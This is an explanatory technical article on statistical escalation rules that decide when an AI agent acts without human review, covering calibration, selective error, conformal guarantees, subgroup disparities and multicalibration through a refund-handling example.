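# Confidence guarantees that hold in every subgroup, for deciding when AI agents act without human review

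## How an escalation rule works and what its error rate means

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its core, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as sending a payment, changing a record or closing a complaint. Checking every action by hand saves a company little labour, but with no checks it has to accept whatever mistakes the agent makes. The usual compromise is an escalation rule, which for each task either lets the agent act alone or passes the task to a person.

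*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea behind escalation rules to Chow, who in 1970 derived when a classifier should decline to classify, given the penalties for an error and for declining. El-Yaniv and Wiener gave the idea its modern form in 2010 as selective prediction, which aims for a low error rate on the cases the system answers without declining too many. Errors matter more with agents because agents act on their wrong answers. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (2026) mentions overwritten records, misdirected money and medical advice that harms a patient. In practice, escalation rules often combine several conditions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives one that escalates when the estimated chance of success is below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when it would exceed a spending limit. Only the threshold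 on the chance of success requires statistics, and any promise about error rates depends on it.

A retailer might receive 10,000 refund requests a month. For each request x, an agent reads the message and the order history and proposes an action, such as paying in full or refusing. A scoring step then assigns a confidence score p(x) between 0 and 1, which the retailer treats as the probability that the action is correct. If p(x) is at or above a threshold t, the agent acts alone. Otherwise, a staff member takes over.

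About 5% of the requests, or 500 a month, are not in English, and some ask for more than $1,000. Each of these is a group, meaning a subset of tasks that the retailer can recognise at the time of the decision. Requests that later turn out to be fraudulent are not a group, because the retailer can't recognise them at that time. Groups can overlap, so a request for $1,400 written in Portuguese belongs to both.

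The score can come from several places. In the clinical audits that *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses as its test case, the agent states its own confidence along with its verdict. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) takes the score from a second model, a verifier that grades the first model's answer and can send it back for revision. In that paper, an answer is correct if a human expert, applying the standard of the job, would accept it. For refunds, the expert could be an experienced clerk.

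### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose a wrong action costs the retailer 100, a review costs 5 and a correct action costs nothing. Suppose also that the reviewer is always right (reviewers who make mistakes change the sum). Acting alone on a request with confidence p then costs (1 − p) × 100 on average, while escalating it costs 5 whatever p is. Acting is the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

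(1 − p) × 100 ≤ 5, that is, when p ≥ 0.95.

A review costs 5, so the agent should act at p = 0.98, where the expected cost of acting is 2, and escalate at p = 0.90, where it is 10.

In general, the threshold is one minus the ratio of the review cost to the error cost. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that no other threshold does better, provided the scores are calibrated. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 0.75; if it costs a hundred times as much, the threshold is 0.99. A wrong decision on a $1,400 order presumably costs more than one on a $14 order, so a single threshold of 0.95 for all refunds is a simplification. Setting an explicit threshold is still useful, because language models left to make this trade-off themselves apply very different thresholds.

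### Calibration

The cost rule treats p as a probability, and nothing in the way a model produces a score forces it to be one. The property the rule needs is calibration: among tasks with confidence v, a fraction v are done correctly. In symbols, with y = 1 for a correct action and y = 0 for a wrong one,

Pr(y = 1 | p(x) = v) = v for every value v that the score takes.

Suppose the retailer's agent handles 600 requests in a month with a score of 0.96, but only 88% of those actions are correct. Based on the score, the expected cost of errors is 4 per request, which is less than the 5 a review costs, so the agent acts without review. Errors actually cost an average of 12 per request, so the retailer pays 7 more per request than it would have paid for review, or 4,200 over the month.

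DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias in the scores has the same effect as moving the threshold. If every score is too high by μ, a threshold of t behaves like t − μ. They also show that expected cost rises with the size of the bias in either direction. The retailer's threshold of 0.95 behaves like 0.91 if scores run 0.04 too high. If they run 0.04 too low, it behaves like 0.99, and staff review requests the agent would have got right 98 times in 100. The paper also tested eight language models, all older than today's leading ones, on decisions such as loan approval and content moderation, and found that overconfidence was more common than underconfidence. The model's implied estimate of its own accuracy was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and test condition, or 66%.

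Using a separate verifier does not solve the problem by itself. Cho and Sun had a small model answer questions about financial reports and a stronger model score its answers over ten rounds of revision. One rule of thumb released an answer once it had scored at least 0.95 in five consecutive rounds. Of the released answers, 5.72% were wrong, which exceeded Cho and Sun's 5% limit. Requiring a score of 1.00 in three consecutive rounds met the limit but released answers for only 1.30% of the tasks, too few to be of much use.

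Miscalibrated scores are simple to repair with labelled examples, meaning past tasks on which a person has recorded whether the action was correct. *Uncertain*, Roth's draft textbook on uncertainty estimation, describes a one-step method that replaces each score v with the fraction of actions scored v that were correct. On the distribution used for the repair, this reduces the calibration error to zero and also lowers the average squared error of the scores.

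But calibration is a weak requirement, and Roth treats it as a sanity check. If the retailer's agent is right on 90% of all requests, a score of 0.90 on every request is perfectly calibrated. That score is useless for choosing which requests to escalate, since a threshold of 0.95 would send all 10,000 to staff. A useful score also has to separate the requests the agent will get right from those it won't.

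### Selective error and the unreviewed-error rate

Three numbers describe an escalation rule in operation. The autonomous share is the fraction of tasks the agent completes without review. Selective error is the number of wrong actions as a share of the tasks the agent acted on alone. The unreviewed-error rate has the same wrong actions on top, but divides them by all tasks, escalated ones included. It follows that

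unreviewed-error rate = autonomous share × selective error.

The two error rates are easy to confuse and can differ widely. Suppose the agent acts alone on 1,000 of the 10,000 requests and gets 200 of those wrong. The unreviewed-error rate is only 2%, but the selective error is 20%, meaning one in five of the refunds that nobody checked is wrong.

The gap also appears in real data. On 1,476 hard financial questions, Cho and Sun looked at a rule that releases the first answer if the verifier scores it at 0.90 or more. The rule released 31.71% of the answers, and 13.46% of those were wrong, so about 4.3% of all tasks ended in a wrong answer that no one reviewed. The rule therefore meets a 5% limit on the unreviewed-error rate but far exceeds a 5% limit on the selective error. Allowing a second attempt raised the selective error only slightly, to 14.44%, but it doubled the number of released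 answers and raised the unreviewed-error rate to about 9%.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call selective error "selective risk" and the unreviewed-error rate "generalized risk", and point out that they measure different things. Selective error is the risk of error in a case the system has already accepted, so it is the figure that matters to a customer whose request no human reviewed. The unreviewed-error rate is the risk that any incoming case ends in an undetected failure. With a perfect reviewer, it determines the retailer's monthly bill for errors, which is 200 wrong actions at 100 each, or 20,000, however many requests staff reviewed.

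The two rates also respond differently to the threshold. Raising t can only remove tasks from the agent, so the unreviewed-error rate cannot rise, but selective error can. If 100 requests score at least 0.95 and the agent gets 4 of them wrong, selective error is 4%. If 20 of those requests score at least 0.99 and 2 of the 4 errors are among them, raising the threshold to 0.99 increases selective error to 10%. Real scores don't guarantee against this, but a perfectly calibrated score would. It would also keep selective error to at most 5% at a threshold of 0.95, because each task the agent handles would have at most a 5% chance of error.

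An agent's overall accuracy also doesn't determine how much it can do alone. Chatrath and colleagues measured how much human review 16 agent systems each needed on 750 clinical audits for agent and reviewer together to reach a required success rate. Two of the systems had nearly equal accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a 76% target, the first needed review on 39.2% of cases and the second on 29.6%. At the retailer's volume, a gap of that size would mean 960 extra reviews a month.

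### Guarantees on average and guarantees for the sample in hand

Many organisations would rather set a limit on the error rate than put a price on errors. They then need to find the threshold that gives the agent as much work as possible while keeping the error rate under a limit α. Nobody knows the true error rate at each threshold, so the retailer has to estimate it from labelled examples. Papers call these examples the calibration set, whether or not the score is calibrated. A different set of examples would have given a different threshold, with a different true error rate, and a guarantee has to account for this chance variation.

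Conformal risk control uses labelled examples to set a threshold that keeps expected loss on the next case below a chosen level. This guarantee is an average over the possible draws of those examples. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) tested the method on medical images in *Conformal Risk Control*, with a limit of 0.10 on the average fraction of polyp pixels that a model misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 labelled images, the mean fraction missed was 0.0987. The standard deviation was 0.0114, so a split only slightly worse than average exceeded the limit. Some of that variation comes from measuring on a finite test set of 781 images, but not all of it.

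For refunds, the variation in the error rate between samples can be calculated exactly. Suppose staff check 999 past requests and the retailer wants at most 5% of requests to end in an unreviewed error. The conformal recipe picks the lowest threshold at which the agent, acting without review, would have made errors on no more than 49 of the 999. (Five per cent of 1,000 is 50, and the recipe counts the next, unseen request as one possible error.) The resulting error rate averages 5% over all the samples the retailer might have drawn, but the rate for the sample it did draw could be higher or lower.

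*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that this variation follows a beta distribution in the original form of the method, which produces sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. This result assumes independent draws from one population. It also applies to the refund case if no two scores tie and the agent would get well over 10% of requests wrong by acting on all of them. The true rate then has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points and exceeds the retailer's 5% limit for about 48% of samples. With only 99 checked requests, the standard deviation is 2.2 points and the true rate exceeds 10% for roughly one sample in 40.

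A guarantee that holds only on average over possible labelled samples is little comfort to a retailer that uses one threshold for a year. The retailer would prefer a high-probability guarantee, under which the threshold it actually uses meets the limit with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled sample. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) obtains such a guarantee by using the beta law to convert a tolerated chance of failure into a stricter cutoff. In the refund example, allowing 40 wrong actions among the 999 instead of 49 brings the chance of a rate above 5% to under one in ten, but it also raises the threshold and sends more cases to review. Broadly, as the number n of labelled examples grows, the safety margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the average guarantee and 1/√n for the high-probability one.

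Selective error is harder to control on either basis, because raising the threshold can increase or decrease it. An earlier method picks the most permissive threshold that looks acceptable on the labelled data. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which this method exceeds its own error limit. Their corrected version controls selective error on average over samples, but they state that this guarantee does not cover each individual threshold.

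Cho and Sun get a high-probability guarantee by testing each candidate rule. They count the errors among the answers the rule would have released and compute the probability of so few errors if the true selective error were exactly α. They approve the rule only if that probability is very small, with a correction for the number of candidates. They then choose the approved rule with the largest autonomous share. If no rule passes, every task goes to a person.

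These guarantees all require the labelled tasks to resemble future ones. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that reordering the labelled and future cases would not change their joint probability. Some of the results need the stronger assumption of independent draws. Both assumptions would fail if a new kind of refund fraud appeared.

Even where the assumption holds, a high-probability guarantee removes only the averaging over samples. The averaging over tasks remains. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* warns that an average guarantee leaves room for systematic shortfalls in one part of the population and a surplus in another, and the 500 requests that are not in English make up only a twentieth of the retailer's month. What the retailer would like is a limit that holds for every group g on a list it has drawn up:

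Pr(wrong action | the agent acted alone and x is in g) ≤ α.

Can one escalation rule meet that guarantee in every group at once, including overlapping groups, with no more labelled examples than a company can afford to collect?

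## How a good average can hide a bad subgroup

A limit on the average error rate does imply a limit for each group, but a loose one. Let e be the retailer's unreviewed-error rate, and let a group make up a share s of all requests. If the rate is e₁ inside the group and e₂ among the other requests, the overall rate is the weighted average

e = s × e₁ + (1 − s) × e₂.

Since e₂ cannot be negative, s × e₁ cannot exceed e. So if e is at most α, then

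e₁ ≤ α / s,

and the group's rate reaches α/s when e equals α and every error falls inside the group.

Suppose the retailer tightens its limit to 1%, which allows 100 unreviewed errors in 10,000 requests. If all 100 errors are among the 500 requests that are not in English, a share of 0.05, the error rate for that group is 20%. If the agent instead makes errors on 0.4% of the other 9,500 requests, which is 38 errors, the limit still allows 62 errors among the 500, a rate of 12.4%. For a group with a share of 1% or less, the agent could get every request wrong and still meet the limit.

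The same inequality holds for selective error, but s is then the group's share of the requests the agent acted on alone. If the agent handles 6,000 requests and only 150 of them are not in English, s is 2.5%. A selective error of 1% allows 60 errors, which is 40% of those 150. (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, prove the inequality for the separate fields of an agent's tool calls, such as the account that receives a payment.)

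The retailer could protect the group with an overall limit alone, using the inequality to set it. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1% in a group that makes up 5% of cases, it would need an overall limit of 0.05%, or five errors a month. That would probably send most of the work back to staff.

### When abstaining widens the gap

The inequality gives the worst case, and a confidence threshold often fails to keep a model well away from it, as Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) showed in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. In principle, if an agent is weaker on requests in other languages, its confidence scores there should be lower, so more of those requests should go to staff and the rest should be fairly safe. The researchers tested how thresholds work in practice by training image and text classifiers on five datasets, each with a cue that usually goes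 with the right answer but sometimes misleads. They raised the threshold step by step and measured accuracy on the cases each model still answered.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Smallest group in the training data | Accuracy in the worst group as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Is the person blond? | Gender | Blond men, 1,387 of 162,770 | Falls |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Waterbird or landbird? | Background | Waterbirds on land, 56 of 4,795 | Mixed |
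| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Is there fluid around the lung? | Chest tube or other device | Fluid but no device, 5,467 of 112,100 | Mixed |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Toxic with a mention, 2,446 of 269,038 | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Does one sentence follow from the other? | Words such as "never" | Entailment with such a word, 1,521 of 206,175 | Rises slowly |

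Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On CelebA, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more, so a customer in that group would have been better off with no threshold. MultiNLI was the mildest case. When the model went from answering everything to answering half, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. The worst group's error rate went from about one and a half times that of the next-worst group to five times.

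Jones and colleagues built a benchmark, the group-agnostic reference, to separate the effect of abstaining from the gap between groups that was already there. At each threshold, it keeps the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real system, but picks them at random, regardless of group. Suppose the retailer's agent would get 9,000 requests right and 1,000 wrong, and a threshold keeps 4,500 of the right actions and 100 of the wrong ones. The reference then keeps half of the right actions and a tenth of the wrong ones in every group. If the agent would get 300 of the 500 non-English requests right, the reference keeps 150 right and 20 wrong, for a selective error of 11.8%. A real error rate above that means the threshold helps this group less than random selection would. On the worst group, the real classifiers did substantially worse than their references.

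Their explanation rests on the margin, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. (Confidence here is on a scale where an even chance counts as zero.) A threshold τ removes every case with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(m) is the fraction of cases with a margin of at most m, the accuracy on what remains is

A(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ)).

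Raising τ shrinks both tails, and accuracy rises only if the tail of errors shrinks faster. If margins follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 84% with no threshold and 96% at τ = 1. With a mean of −0.5, the same threshold lowers accuracy from 31% to 18%, because it increases the ratio of confident errors to confident successes. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of symmetric distributions that includes the bell curve, a higher threshold raises accuracy in groups that were above 50% before any abstention and lowers it in groups that were below.

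Most groups an agent serves will presumably have accuracy above 50%, but that only protects them from the steady decline. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst groups started above 50%, but their accuracy rose and then fell because their margins were skewed towards confident errors. If a weak group's margins have the same shape as everyone else's but are shifted down, the group does no better than the reference at any threshold. The proof requires a log-concave shape, such as a bell curve.

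These experiments are harsher than the retailer's problem because each group combines the cue with the true answer, and such groups collect exactly the cases where the cue misleads. Nobody could recognise a "blond man" before deciding whether he is blond, but the retailer can recognise a request in Portuguese when it arrives.

Jones and colleagues also found a partial remedy, which was to train the models to minimise loss in the worst group instead of on average. Accuracy before abstention became much more even across groups, and the threshold then helped every worst group about as much as the reference did. This training requires group labels, and a company that rents its model from a vendor can rarely retrain it that way.

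### What later work found

*Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) reports the same effect for numerical predictions. On an insurance dataset, as the model abstained more often, its predictions of medical costs improved for women, who were the majority, but got worse for men. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports that abstaining on uncertain cases improved income predictions overall, but the rate of missed high earners still differed by up to 40 percentage points between white men and Black women.

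This problem is not universal, though. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, compared models that match images to text descriptions with the group-agnostic reference. On Waterbirds, error in the worst group exceeded the reference in five of six set-ups, for instance 28.1% against 22.7%. On NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in six kinds of surroundings, error in the worst group never clearly exceeded the reference. Changing the confidence score made abstention much more even across groups on Waterbirds, but on NICO++ it raised error in the worst group by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

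The closest match to the refund agent is in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026). Yao, Zhou and colleagues gave commercial decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, and applied a threshold of 0.9 throughout. Selective error stayed at or below 8.2% in every language, but OpenAI's model handled 59% of the English requests autonomously, compared with 36% of the Swahili and 27% of the Javanese. Lower accuracy explains only part of this difference. Among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version cleared the threshold 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average. Translating everything into English first cut that gap to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

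A weak group can get more errors or less automation, depending on the task. On a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Yao and colleagues saw the error rate among accepted answers reach 29% in Urdu. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) found the same split in *XDecideBench*, using thresholds fitted on English to target 5% error. On the sentence task, the error rate among accepted answers was 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French, and for one model it averaged 22.4% across Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu. On the assistant requests, error rates mostly stayed near 5%, but one model accepted only 10.8% of Swahili decisions, compared with 46.8% of English ones.

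Automating less is sometimes the correct response when a confidence score does a poor job of separating right answers from wrong ones. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, tested seven open models on exam questions in 16 African languages. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 60% of the time, against 82% in English. On average, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions while keeping to its English error rate, although a perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed about half. Recalibration that keeps the order of the scores cannot raise that figure. It is unclear how much of this is due to language, because the difference in ranking almost vanished when Grimbly compared the African languages with only the hardest English questions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026)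 notes that enforcing the same error limit separately in each group doesn't equalise automation either, because a group with more errors gets less of it.

### Why a guarantee for every single task is out of reach

A customer might want a limit that holds for their exact request, including its wording, amount and order history. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines the same demand applied to prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown number with a chosen probability. In the paper's example, a doctor predicts how far a patient's blood pressure will fall, and each patient wants a range that is right 95% of the time for people exactly like them, not just across all patients.

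Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 had already proved that such a guarantee is useless if it has to hold for every possible distribution of the data, because the intervals must have infinite expected length wherever exact cases do not recur. In rough outline, suppose the distribution changes only for people almost identical to one patient, so that their outcomes lie far from anything in the data. If that group is small enough, a sample will almost never include anyone from it, so the method receives the same data as before and returns the same interval. But the guarantee must also hold for the changed distribution, so the interval must already contain those distant outcomes, wherever they lie.

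The same argument applies to agents, although an agent's action is either right or wrong and has no interval to widen. Labelled examples cannot rule out that the agent always fails on requests exactly like the one it is handling. A rule that limits the unreviewed-error rate to 1% for each individual request, with no assumptions about the distribution, can therefore give the agent at most a 1% chance of acting without review on almost any given request. Letting the agent act on a random 1% of requests, without using the confidence score, would do just as well.

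A similar limit applies to the score itself. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves that without assumptions, a confidence interval for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at given features has a minimum width that more data cannot reduce, again where exact cases do not recur. A method can do better if similar requests have similar chances of success, because it can then pool them and approach an individual guarantee as the data grow. That assumption is risky for refund messages, since a single "not" can reverse the right action.

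### Between the average and the individual

Barber and colleagues show that protecting every group above a certain size, rather than every individual, is still too much to ask. Suppose the guarantee must hold at 95% in every conceivable subset with at least 10% of the patients. Demanding 99.5% coverage overall would achieve this, because even if all the misses fell in one such subset, they would make up at most 5% of it, but the intervals would be very wide. They prove that, when exact cases do not recur, no method does essentially better. The refund example helps explain why, because if any 500 requests count as a group, some group contains all 100 of the month's errors.

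Choosing the groups in advance does work. Barber and colleagues give a method that computes a cutoff for each group on a list and applies the most cautious one to any case that belongs to several. Whether the resulting intervals are narrow enough to be useful depends on the list's VC dimension, the largest number of cases from which the groups can pick out every possible subset. If the dimension exceeds roughly twice the number of labelled examples, the intervals can be as uselessly wide as if the list contained every subset. If it is small compared with the number of examples expected in the smallest protected group, the intervals come close to the best of their type. Ordinary lists easily meet this second condition, because K groups have a VC dimension of at most log₂ K, which means at most 9 for a list of 1,000. Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal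 Prediction*, shows that a standard regression method on held-out data achieves group guarantees at essentially the best possible rate.

Listing only one group, "all requests", gives the average guarantee, and listing every subset requires the impossible one, so the retailer has to choose a list in between. Within each listed group, the guarantee is still only an average. Suppose 100 of the 500 non-English requests are in Portuguese. A 1% limit on the 500 allows five errors. Unless Portuguese is also listed, all five could be in Portuguese requests, which would be an error rate of 5% for that language.

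## Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Once the retailer has a list of groups, it can either set a separate threshold for each one or repair the confidence score so that a single threshold works in all of them. After a successful repair, a score of 0.95 means a 95% chance of success among non-English requests, among requests for more than $1,000 and in every other group on the list. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) defined a weak and a strong version of this goal in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* and gave an algorithm for each. They were thinking of predictions about people, such as whether a borrower will repay a mortgage, and worried that a lender might give everyone in a poor community the same low score instead of finding out who would repay. The mathematics is the same for an agent, with y = 1 meaning a correct action instead of a repaid loan.

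### The two definitions

Let g(x) = 1 if request x belongs to group g and g(x) = 0 otherwise, and let P(g) be the group's share of all requests. The weak version is multiaccuracy, which requires average confidence to match average correctness in every listed group:

E[p(x) | x in g] = E[y | x in g] for every g on the list.

Nobody can achieve this exactly from a finite sample, so the working definition allows an error ε:

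|E[g(x) (y − p(x))]| ≤ ε for every g on the list.

This average covers all requests, including those outside the group, so it weights the error by the group's size. The gap inside the group can be as large as ε/P(g). Suppose the agent's average confidence on the 500 non-English requests is 0.93, but it gets 81% of them right. The gap inside the group is 0.12. Since the group makes up 5% of all requests, the weighted error is 0.05 × 0.12 = 0.006, which is within a tolerance of 0.01.

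Multiaccuracy is weak because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the agent gets 81% of the non-English requests right regardless of their score, then scoring half of them 1.00 and the other half 0.62 gives the correct average. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent would act alone on the 250 requests scored 1.00 and get 19% of them wrong.

The strong version, multicalibration, prevents this by requiring calibration inside every group:

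Pr(y = 1 | p(x) = v, x in g) = v for every g on the list and every score v.

To measure how far a score is from this ideal, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) adds up the biases at all confidence levels:

Σ_v |E[g(x) 1{p(x) = v} (v − y)]| ≤ ε for every g on the list,

where 1{p(x) = v} equals 1 for requests with score v and 0 for the rest. The absolute value sits inside the sum, so overconfidence at one level no longer cancels underconfidence at another. In the example with scores of 1.00 and 0.62, both halves of the group are off by 0.19, and the error is 0.05 × 0.19 = 0.0095. Moving the absolute value outside the sum would give multiaccuracy again, so a multicalibrated score is always multiaccurate with the same ε. If "all requests" is on the list, the score is also calibrated in the ordinary sense.

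Definitions differ in how much error they allow in small groups. The formula above allows a total bias of ε/P(g) inside the group. Roth squares the biases and allows an average of α/P(g), so the typical bias can grow in proportion to 1/√P(g). As a group shrinks, sampling error grows at this same rate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues require the same accuracy α in every group, but they list only groups above a minimum size and ignore a fraction α of each one. They also measure the bias at each level relative to the number of people at that level. If they measured it relative to the whole population, a predictor could meet the limit despite large biases by using many levels with very few people at each. Adding up the biases, as in the formula above, also prevents this.

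Multicalibrated scores can still differ between groups when the groups' outcomes differ. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It then rains on eight days in the first city and on two in the second. The mayor of the first city could complain that its sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the second city's, but nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny. Similarly, the gap in automation that Yao and colleagues found between languages would persist under a multicalibrated score, to the extent that it reflects real differences in reliability.

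### Correcting the scores one bias at a time

The algorithm can start from any score, even a constant 0.5. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow intervals, which splits each group into cells such as "non-English requests that score about 0.95". It then works as follows:

1. Take a group and a confidence level, and skip the cell if it contains too few requests.
2. Compare the average score in the cell with the fraction of its requests that the agent got right.
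3. If they differ by more than the tolerance, shift every score in the cell by the difference, without going below 0 or above 1.
4. Continue through the groups and levels until a full pass finds nothing to correct.

Because groups overlap, a correction in one group can create a bias in another. Suppose 450 requests score 0.95 and are non-English, for more than $1,000, or both. (No other requests in these two groups have scores close to the new values below.)

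| Requests scored 0.95 | Number | Correct | First correction | Second correction | Third correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-English, up to $1,000 | 150 | 126 (84%) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Non-English, over $1,000 | 50 | 34 (68%) | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| English, over $1,000 | 250 | 240 (96%) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The agent got 160 of the 200 non-English requests right, so the first correction lowers their scores to 0.80. Among requests over $1,000, 50 now score 0.80, but the agent got only 68% of those right, so the second correction lowers their scores to 0.68. The agent got 84% of the remaining 150 non-English requests right, so the third correction raises their scores from 0.80 to 0.84. The only remaining bias is 0.01, in the English requests. With a threshold of 0.95, the agent would originally have acted on all 450 requests and got 50 wrong, or 11%. After the corrections,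 it acts on 250 and gets 10 wrong, or 4%.

In practice, the retailer has to estimate these fractions from labelled examples. Each cell depends on earlier corrections, so an algorithm that reuses the same examples can fit chance patterns in them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by limiting the information the algorithm gets from the data. It submits its current average for a cell and receives only confirmation if that average is close enough. Otherwise, it receives an estimate of the correct average with a little noise added. The method comes from differential privacy, the study of how to answer questions about a dataset without revealing much about any single record, and it allows the algorithm to use one sample for the whole run.

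### Why the corrections come to an end

Since a correction can create new biases, the algorithm might conceivably go round in circles. To show that it doesn't, one can track the average squared error of the score, E[(p(x) − y)²]. Take a cell that contains a share m of all requests, all with score v, and let v′ be the fraction the agent got right. For each request, changing the score from v to v′ lowers the squared error by

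(v − y)² − (v′ − y)² = (v − v′)(v + v′ − 2y).

The average of y in the cell is v′, so the average reduction there is (v − v′)², and the total squared error falls by m(v − v′)². In the table, the first correction lowers the total by 200 × 0.15² = 4.5, the second by 0.72 and the third by 0.24. Such corrections never raise the squared error, and it cannot go below zero, so only a limited number of them can be large.

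Roth uses this to bound the number of rounds. His version rounds all scores to multiples of α and always corrects the cell where m(v − v′)² is largest. As long as some group exceeds its limit, the bias is spread over at most 1/α + 1 levels, so correcting the worst cell lowers the squared error by at least α²/2. Rounding the new score raises the error by at most α²/4. Each round therefore lowers the error by at least α²/4, and because the error starts at 1 or less, the algorithm stops in fewer than 4/α² rounds. Without the rounding, each correction could add a new confidence level, and progress would slow as the cells got smaller.

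This bound does not depend on the number of groups, but it is very pessimistic. To reduce the typical bias to about 0.045 in a group with a 5% share, the retailer needs α = 0.0001, which gives a bound of 400 million rounds. Starting from a score with a squared error of 0.09 instead of 1 reduces the bound to 36 million rounds, whereas the example in the table needed three.

The retailer can achieve multiaccuracy without the rounds. Roth shows that it can add one constant per group to the existing score and choose the constants by least squares. No group still has a bias after this, because changing that group's constant would then lower the squared error further. This is an ordinary regression with group membership as the inputs.

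The same argument shows that the repair reduces accuracy only slightly, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that any existing predictor can be repaired with at most a slight increase in squared error, and that where the repair changes the predictions a lot, it improves them. Requiring equal error rates across groups does not guarantee this. The retailer's agent may still act alone on fewer requests, as in the table, because the old score had sent it requests it could not handle.

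### Searching a long list of groups

With a dozen groups, the algorithm can check every cell. But suppose the retailer records 30 yes-or-no facts about each request and wants to protect every group defined by the answers to four of them, such as non-English requests for more than $1,000 from new customers without a receipt. That makes 438,480 groups. With 20 confidence levels, the algorithm would have to check almost 8.8 million cells in each pass.

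Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turn the search for a biased group into the learning problem of finding a pattern in the errors. They first remove any overall bias at a given confidence level. They then label each request at that level with half the difference between its score and its outcome, (p(x) − y)/2, and label all other requests 0. Membership in a group is correlated with these labels if the agent is overconfident in that group at that level, and with their negatives if it is underconfident.

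A weak agnostic learner is an algorithm that does this with a guarantee. If some group on the list has a correlation above ρ with the labels, the learner returns a function h(x), with values between −1 and 1, whose correlation with them is above a smaller number τ. The learner is called weak because τ can be much smaller than ρ, and agnostic because no group has to explain the errors fully. The function h need not correspond to any group on the list. Subtracting a small multiple of h(x) from the scores at that level still lowers the squared error, so the argument that the algorithm eventually stops still holds. When the learner finds nothing at any level, no sufficiently large group has a bias above the tolerance.

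For some kinds of groups, no fast weak agnostic learner is known. Multicalibration can't avoid this difficulty, because Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove the converse, that any fast way to multicalibrate over a class of groups could be used to build a fast weak agnostic learner for that class. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the running time of multicalibration must in general grow at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. A company can still search for biased groups by training an ordinary classifier to predict the agent's errors, but finding none is only evidence, not proof, that none remain.

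### What multicalibration guarantees at the threshold

Suppose the score has a multicalibration error of at most ε and the agent acts alone when p(x) ≥ t. Write P(g and acted on) for the share of all requests that are in group g and have a score of at least t. Wrong actions in this set, as a share of all requests, equal

E[g(x) 1{p(x) ≥ t} (1 − y)] = E[g(x) 1{p(x) ≥ t} (1 − p(x))] + E[g(x) 1{p(x) ≥ t} (p(x) − y)].

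The first term on the right is the error the scores admit to. Every score in the set is at least t, so this term is at most (1 − t) × P(g and acted on). The second term is the overconfidence. It adds up the biases at the levels from t upwards, and since the biases at all levels together come to at most ε in absolute value, so do these. Dividing by P(g and acted on) gives

selective error in g ≤ 1 − t + ε / P(g and acted on).

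The bound holds for every threshold and every listed group at once, including groups that overlap.

Suppose t = 0.95, ε = 0.003 and the agent acts alone on 300 of the 500 non-English requests, so that P(g and acted on) = 0.03. The bound is then 0.05 + 0.003/0.03 = 0.15, three times the 5% that the threshold seems to imply. An ε of 0.003 amounts to 30 requests a month, and all 30 could be among the 300. Together with the 15 errors that a score of 0.95 allows, that makes 45 errors. In a group where the agent acts on 3,000 requests, the same 30 would raise the bound only from 5% to 6%.

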